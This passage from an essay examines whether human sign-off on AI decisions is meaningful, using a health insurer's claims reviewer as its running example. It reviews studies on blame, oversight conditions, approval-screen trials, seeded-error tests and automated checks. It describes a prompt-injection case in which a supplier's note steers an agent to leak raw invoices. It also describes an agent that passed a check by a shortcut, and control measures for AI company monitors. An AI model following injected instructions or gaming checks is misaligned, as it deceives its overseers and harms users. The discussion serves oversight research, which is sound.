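- protecting the dignity of the person affected
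- being accountable
- standing in as a sign that someone has done something about the risks of automation
- slowing the process down
- keeping a human in a job
- helping people use the system

One person can have several of these roles at once, and policymakers rarely specify which they want. An insurer might tell a regulator that its claims reviewer corrects errors, but give her a workload much better suited to a stand-in. When an error gets through, the insurer can blame her for failing at a job it never gave her time to do. Crootof and colleagues think it can be legitimate to hold a human responsible if that person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Someone without these may only be a "liability sponge", a term they take from Elish and Tim Hwang.

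Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud. An audit found that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, as were 44% of those a human had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Even so, when 44% of reviewed accusations are wrong, it would be strange to question only the reviewer and not whoever kept the system running.

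### Whom people blame

*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference paper, tests how ordinary people distribute responsibility. Participants read about a hospital's AI triage system that misclassified a patient, who died as a result. They rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it, and the hospital board that commissioned it.

In the first experiment, each of 260 participants read one of three versions, in which the nurse had to authorise the AI's decisions, intervened only when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. Ratings of the nurse were about the same in the first two versions, and both differed from the third by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect. Ratings of the IT staff and the board also depended on whether the nurse had any control, though less strongly. Ratings of the AI hardly changed.

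Participants therefore cared little about Baum and Laux's distinction between a gate and a switch. If an insurer changed its reviewer from one to the other, the public might blame her just as much for a wrongful denial.

The second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied whether the system met two conditions from a philosophical account of meaningful human control. The system had to respond to the reasons that the relevant people would consider decisive, and its behaviour had to be traceable to at least one person who understood its abilities, limits and likely effects. Whether it met these conditions affected how participants judged the IT staff and the board, but had no detectable effect on how they judged the nurse.

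This fits Elish's account, because evidence of bad design increased the blame on the IT staff and the board without reducing the blame on the nurse. The paper calls the effects on the IT staff and the board pronounced, but they explain only about 2% and 3% of the variation in ratings. The experiments also used a single story about a death, and as described they didn't vary the nurse's workload or the consequences she would face for overruling the AI. People might judge her more kindly if they knew she had 72 seconds for each patient and a limit on overrides.

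### Whether to excuse the approver

It seems unfair to blame someone for an outcome she couldn't have prevented. Blaming the claims reviewer also fixes very little, because if the insurer fires her, her replacement gets the same 400 claims and the same cutoff.

A formula from American negligence law, which Htin applies to AI oversight, supports this view. A party is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose that ten minutes spent reading a denial costs the insurer $8 in wages, that reading would prevent a wrongful denial one time in 50, and that a wrongful denial does $5,000 of harm. The expected harm from not reading is $100, so the insurer is negligent if it won't pay for the reading. The burden on the reviewer is much greater, because reading every file means missing her quota and probably losing her job.

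But excusing approvers may weaken their incentive to resist. If the reviewer knows nobody will hold her responsible, she might stop using her four overrides or adding notes that help patients appeal. Deployers might also prefer approvers who risk nothing by signing. And personal liability can strengthen an approver's position. A doctor who says "I could lose my licence if I sign this unread" gives her employer a reason to back down that a claims reviewer may not be able to give.

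The argument about incentives is strongest for senior professionals. If the allegations against Cigna are right, its medical directors signed denials faster than they could read them. They had medical licences and could probably have found other work more easily than most claims staff. Professional discipline might well have made some of them refuse.

More liability could easily make someone like the claims reviewer less willing to overrule the system. Htin describes social workers who are blamed for ignoring the data if they override a predictive tool and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing the tool's bias if they follow it and it discriminates. Someone in that position will tend to choose whatever is easier to defend afterwards, which is usually agreeing with the system.

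A reasonable compromise is to hold approvers responsible for what they could have done without unacceptable harm to themselves. The reviewer should answer for ignoring an obvious error in a file she read while she still had overrides left. She should also answer for certifying that she had read a file when she hadn't, unless the insurer made that a condition of keeping her job. She shouldn't have to answer for the 27 denials that resulted from the new cutoff and that she had no time to read.

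The signer's responsibility does not have to reduce the insurer's. An outcome can have several causes, so a court can find that she was careless and still make the insurer pay the patient in full. The insurer could then gain little in court by blaming her, and evidence that she had no time to read the file would count against whoever set her quota.

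## Conditions that make a sign-off meaningful, and the evidence for them

An insurer could avoid much of this trouble by giving the claims reviewer a job she can do. Researchers have published several lists of what an overseer needs. These lists cover knowledge and power well, but they cover the consequences of refusing to sign off less thoroughly.

### Two lists

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They propose that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions:

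- *Causal power*: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the risk and about what she can do to reduce it.
- *Self-control*: she can choose any course of action open to her and follow through.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other interests.

The EDPS's conditions for effective oversight closely match these. According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions also make someone morally responsible. Each comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

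They exclude "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference. Their examples are a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores what the overseer does. The NaviHealth staff whose objections physicians set aside had something close to a pseudo-option.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. Its four conditions for meaningful oversight are that people must know what the system can do, observe what it is doing, control its behaviour, and intervene in time when it fails. Passi and Singh argue that intervention depends on the other three. Builders still tend to focus on intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent did.

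In one of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to calculate how fast each of several fruit flies moved with a light on and off, then average the results. It used only one fly. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the answer fell within the allowed margin. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they looked at how the agent had worked. A claims reviewer who checks only whether a discharge date looks reasonable could similarly miss that the AI had ignored most of the patient's file.

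But showing people everything doesn't help much either. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The laboratory's lead researcher preferred a simple plot of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so the two lines should move in opposite directions, and he can see at once if they don't. A line in the patient's file showing when she last managed the stairs might give a reviewer a similarly quick check. Such checks can miss errors, since a shift of one video frame could attach every label to the wrong moment while the plot still looked plausible.

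Passi and Singh place more of the burden on deployers. They want organisations to specify who can halt an agent, demand a rerun or contest a result before anyone relies on it, and to give those people time and training.

### What the lists leave out

Suppose the reviewer has used her four overrides and reads a denial that she knows is wrong and wants to correct. The software still lets her override it, but doing so could get her fired. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, and this override seems to be real but unattractive. They say that an overseer must be "free in their actions in a relevant sense", which could cover fear of dismissal, but their examples of lost self-control are sleep deprivation, intoxication and seizures. On a narrow reading of that requirement, she meets all four conditions and still approves the denial.

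Other fields suggest four more conditions by analogy. The approver must be able to refuse without intolerable consequences (from the law of duress) and have access to independent advice (from undue influence). Managers shouldn't monitor only dissent (from research on coercive control), and the approver should have reasons she can defend to the patient (from relational autonomy). In the table, "untested" means that no known trial has varied the condition and measured what approvers decided.

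| Condition | Source | A way to measure it | Evidence that it changes decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her refusal changes the outcome | Both lists | Share of her overrides that still stand when the insurer pays or denies | Untested |
| She can see and understand the relevant facts | Both lists | Share of seeded errors she catches | One small trial |
| She has time and can stay attentive | Sterz and colleagues | Catch rate early and late in a shift | Suggestive |
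| She wants the right outcome | Sterz and colleagues | Whether she misses more errors that save the insurer money than errors that cost it money | Untested |
| She can refuse at a tolerable cost | Duress | Share of her approvals that she confidentially marks as wrong | Untested |
| Managers check approvals as well as overrides | Coercive control | Share of each that managers read | Untested |
| She can get independent advice | Undue influence | How often a colleague who hasn't seen the recommendation disagrees with it | Untested |
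| She can defend her reasons | Relational autonomy | Whether she reopens a file after an objection that the AI's explanation doesn't cover | Untested |

Some of these conditions interact. Sterz and colleagues expect accountability to make overseers more attentive, but warn that people may stop overriding a system if they have to file a report each time. The insurer could avoid this by asking for reasons on a random sample of all decisions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that overseers are more likely to have fitting intentions if their work is satisfying, though it accepts that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

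### Trials of remedies

The most direct test of a remedy concerns what the approver sees. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, study requests that look harmless because the problem occurred several steps earlier. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor, who is an approved recipient.

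Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers and assigned each to one of four approval screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
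| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

On the last screen, for example, the volunteer read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. This statement was linked to the evidence, but the volunteer had to judge whether the transfer broke the rules. For the claims reviewer, an equivalent statement might be "Payment stops on Friday. The patient lives alone and has not yet climbed stairs."

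Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising it around the consequence is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a link across several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. Hossain and colleagues didn't register their analysis in advance. Half of the requests were unsafe, probably far more than most approvers see at work. People still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests with the best screen.

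Another remedy is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Sterz and colleagues explain that an early recommendation draws attention to whatever supports it. They cite research in which making people spend time thinking about a case before deciding partly countered this effect, although people liked the system less. Mitchell and colleagues go further and propose that approvers record a decision before the recommendation appears.

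Recording a view first may not stop a reviewer from abandoning it. Analysts in the farm trial who stated a preference first often gave it up when the agent disagreed. They had only told the agent what they preferred, though, and reviewers might be more likely to keep a view they had officially recorded. An official record would at least let the insurer see when a recommendation changed a reviewer's mind, and independent clinicians could check whether the change was an improvement.

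The AI could also present the best case for paying a claim and the best case for denying it. The farm trial didn't test this, and no one has tested it with approvers working through a queue. The two arguments might balance each other, but they might also both omit the same evidence, such as a doctor's letter.

Better evidence supports a different way of presenting alternatives. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that produce a set of possible answers, with a guaranteed minimum probability that the right one is among them. If the set contains one answer, the system decides; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. In some tasks, restricting people to this set made the final decisions more accurate. This method wouldn't have helped the hip patient, whose reviewers also chose from a shortlist, unless the system had some reliable way to learn which plans were right.

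Approvers might also do better with fewer, larger approvals. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews it as a whole. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, which fits this idea but has other explanations. A proper trial would randomly assign people to review the same errors in either ten small approvals or one large one. The grouped decisions also have to be related. Reviewing all the decisions about one patient's recovery together could reveal a pattern that would be hidden if someone approved denials for 40 unrelated patients with one click.

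Of these conditions, protecting people who refuse to sign off has the least evidence behind it. In a drone-oversight experiment, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. This suggests that having a choice affects how people see their role, but it doesn't show whether the claims reviewer would override more errors if the insurer promised not to punish her.

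Software can at least stop other people from bypassing her decision. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a separate program hold the only credentials for carrying out an irreversible action. The program acts only if it finds a valid approval tied to the exact document, the evidence the approver saw and the policy in force. If the claims office worked this way, a manager who wanted to reinstate a denial would have to record his own decision. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design by replaying 271,035 recorded cases of code review, translation and writing assistance, not by studying approvers. Because the program checks that a valid approval exists, it would accept one from a reviewer who clicked without reading.

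### Testing approvers with known errors

The insurer can test whether any of these remedies work by seeding errors. It takes a closed claim on which independent clinicians agree, attaches a wrong recommendation and puts it in the reviewer's queue. If she approves it, the system stops the decision before it affects anyone. The insurer must also count how many good recommendations she rejects, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every seeded error.

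Regulators already require similar tests in other fields. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images to measure how often the screeners notice them. US clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside patients' samples or face sanctions. Only the regulator's testers know the test samples' results beforehand. The laboratory example suggests that the deployer, which sets the working conditions, should answer for poor performance on such a test.

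Suppose a reviewer catches 7 of 50 seeded errors. Her catch rate is 14%, but with a different 50 she might have caught five or ten. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate of 0.14, $n$ is 50, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 7% to 26%. Fifty errors are enough to show that she misses most of them, but not to measure small improvements. If she caught 12 of 50 after the insurer redesigned her screen, the rise from 14% to 24% could easily be due to chance. If she caught 70 of 500 errors, the interval would narrow to between 11% and 17%.

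A missed error also doesn't show why the reviewer missed it. She may not have opened the file, may have read it and agreed with the AI, or may have been afraid to object. The insurer can learn more by following the error through the whole process. The log shows whether she opened the file, and a confidential form lets her mark an approval she disagrees with. If she overrides the recommendation, the insurer can let the case continue until just before payment to see whether her manager reverses her decision.

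*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, suggests periodic tests of this kind for financial firms. It would classify an AI agent partly by its approval logs. If people approve everything reflexively, the firm would have to describe the agent as one that does the whole task itself and asks for help when unsure, even if its settings require a person to approve every material action.

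Pistillo and colleagues' November 2026 report for Apollo Research proposes two ways to test AI companies with seeded errors. In the first, testers would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, among the work of a company's agents and count how many got past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. In the second, testers would insert flawed proposals from AI agents into decisions that a company reserves for people, such as whether to start a large training run or deploy a model internally, and count how many the responsible people overrode. Pistillo and colleagues want a US government standards centre to develop these measurements into a common reporting standard.

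Measuring reserved decisions addresses sign-off more directly but would be harder. A company may make only a few such decisions a year. If its executives caught four of five flawed proposals, their detection rate would be 80%, with an interval from about 38% to 96%. Executives might also know which training runs their company was planning, so a fictitious one could be hard to pass off as real. Testers could get more data by planting errors in the summaries and test results that support real proposals, as long as they corrected the errors before anyone acted on them.

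### When approvers know about the tests

Pistillo and colleagues caution that seeded-error tests probably overstate how well reviewers do in ordinary work, because they behave differently when they suspect a test. A reviewer who hears that the insurer is running a trial this week may read every file, then go back to approving most files unread when the trial ends.

One response is for the insurer to test reviewers continuously, telling them that some files are tests but never which ones. Reviewers then have reason to suspect that any file is a test, so their extra care benefits real patients too, and the catch rate reflects how they work under continuous testing. This holds only while they can't recognise the tests. The insurer should compare how long reviewers spend on test files and real files of similar length, because a large difference would suggest that they can tell them apart.

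Reviewers could also learn to look only for the kinds of error that testers plant. Clinicians could reduce this risk by basing new tests on mistakes that patients have uncovered through appeals. Mitchell and colleagues add that any monitoring of approvers is workplace surveillance, and that employers may use the data to evaluate performance. They suggest that missed errors could instead lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. If the insurer disciplined reviewers for each missed error, they might start rejecting good recommendations to protect themselves.

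### Redesigning the claims reviewer's job

Suppose the AI recommends paying 340 of the day's 400 claims in full and denying the other 60 wholly or partly. In a redesigned job, an executive signs a rule that lets the system pay the 340 without individual sign-off, and reviewers read a random 15 of them each day to check that the rule still works. People judge all 60 denials.

For each file, the reviewer spends ten minutes on the medical records and enters her own decision. She then sees the AI's recommendation and a statement of its consequences, and takes two minutes to reach a final decision. Approving and overriding both require one sentence of explanation. She can override any number of recommendations and can ask a colleague who hasn't seen the recommendation for an opinion. Her manager can change her decision only by reading the file and signing a new decision, and her appraisal is based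 on a random sample of all her decisions.

An eight-hour day has 480 minutes. If breaks and discussions of difficult cases take 60, she can handle 35 files. Two contain seeded errors and three are second opinions for colleagues, which leaves 30 real claims of her own. At $48 an hour, the costs compare as follows:

| | Old job | Redesigned job |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a person signs each day | 400 | 75 |
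| Time per file | 72 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Real claims per reviewer per day | 400 | 30 |
| Reviewers needed | 1 | 2.5 |
| Wages per day | $384 | $960 |

The change costs an extra $576 a day, or $1.44 for each of the 400 claims. Giving all 400 the same attention would take more than 13 reviewers and cost about $5,120 a day, so most of the saving comes from choosing which decisions need a person.

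In the old job, the reviewer judges about one claim in ten, so she reads about six of the 60 denials. In the new job, she reads all 60, which adds 54 readings a day. If, as before, one reading in 50 prevents a wrongful denial that would do $5,000 of harm, the extra reading prevents about $5,400 of harm a day. It would be worth its $576 cost even if only one reading in about 470 prevented a wrongful denial. But the insurer pays that cost while patients receive most of the benefit, so the insurer may not make the change unless a regulator or a court gives it a reason to.

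Reviewers would catch more errors in the new job only if they used the time well. With two seeded errors a day, the insurer would have 50 results for each reviewer after five working weeks. If a reviewer still caught only seven, the extra ten minutes would have achieved very little, and the insurer should look for another explanation for the missed errors. The insurer might also try to save money by reclassifying decisions. If the doctor asks for 20 days of rehabilitation and the system approves ten, that is a partial denial, and a reviewer should see it.

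### The case for removing the sign-off

Some critics would object that improving approvers' jobs helps preserve a bad policy. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. He found that the documents assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, while most of the research suggests that people can't do so reliably. He argues that the policies therefore fail to help and also do harm, by making faulty algorithms look acceptable and letting agencies and vendors blame the people operating them.

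The claims office illustrates his point. If the vendor trained the AI to reduce payouts, the insurer's main mistake was buying it. A conscientious reviewer might catch some wrongful denials, but her signature also makes the system easier to defend.

Green would let a government agency use an algorithm only after it justifies in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review this justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without democratic approval. Like a sign-off, a written justification can become a formality, and private insurers have no obvious equivalent of democratic approval. But Green seems right that a deployer who claims its approvers catch errors should test them before relying on them. His evidence doesn't show that approvers would fail under much better conditions, because few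 deployers have provided them.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that even a good reviewing job may get worse over time. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper about an "irony of automation": the more a system does, the less practice its operators get at stepping in. They also describe a feedback loop. If a vendor treats approvals as signs of success, a tired reviewer's click helps train the next version of the AI, which may then learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that make careful review less likely.

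Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The distinction is fair, but their evidence of declining skill comes largely from students, essay writers and people's own accounts of working with AI, so it is uncertain how quickly professional approvers lose skill. They recommend combining several safeguards, including regular work without AI, rather than removing the human. Reviewers get that practice every day if they judge each file before seeing the AI's recommendation.

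Others would replace empty approvals with automated checks. Hsu and colleagues suggest that an agent with no human approver can be safer than one with an unreliable human fallback, if tests show that the agent stops safely when something goes wrong. Hossain and colleagues also tested the software that supplied the facts for their approval screen, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions by itself, the share of attacks that did harm fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, with a small loss of legitimate work. Anthropic's automated check stopped a far greater number of dangerous commands than the company's paid testers did.

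These checks had a clear standard to apply. Software can trace whether a file contains raw invoices, but there may be no such rule for whether a patient can manage at home. Bindschaedler and colleagues would let an automated rule replace a reviewer only if the organisation states which cases it covers, what it checks, what it can't check and how to reverse it. For example, a company might automatically accept changes to a program's documentation but never to its security code. An AI check may also fail on the same cases as the AI it checks. Pistillo and colleagues raise this risk about the monitors in AI companies.

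The choice between a person and a check therefore depends on which errors each catches. Suppose the insurer tests both on the same 50 planted errors. The reviewer catches seven and the automated check catches 40, including six of her seven. Removing her sign-off from this kind of claim would let through one more error in 50, and she could spend the time on files that the check can't judge. If the check had missed all seven errors she caught, the insurer should keep both.

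In Europe, removing an empty approval might also give the patient back her rights against automated decisions.
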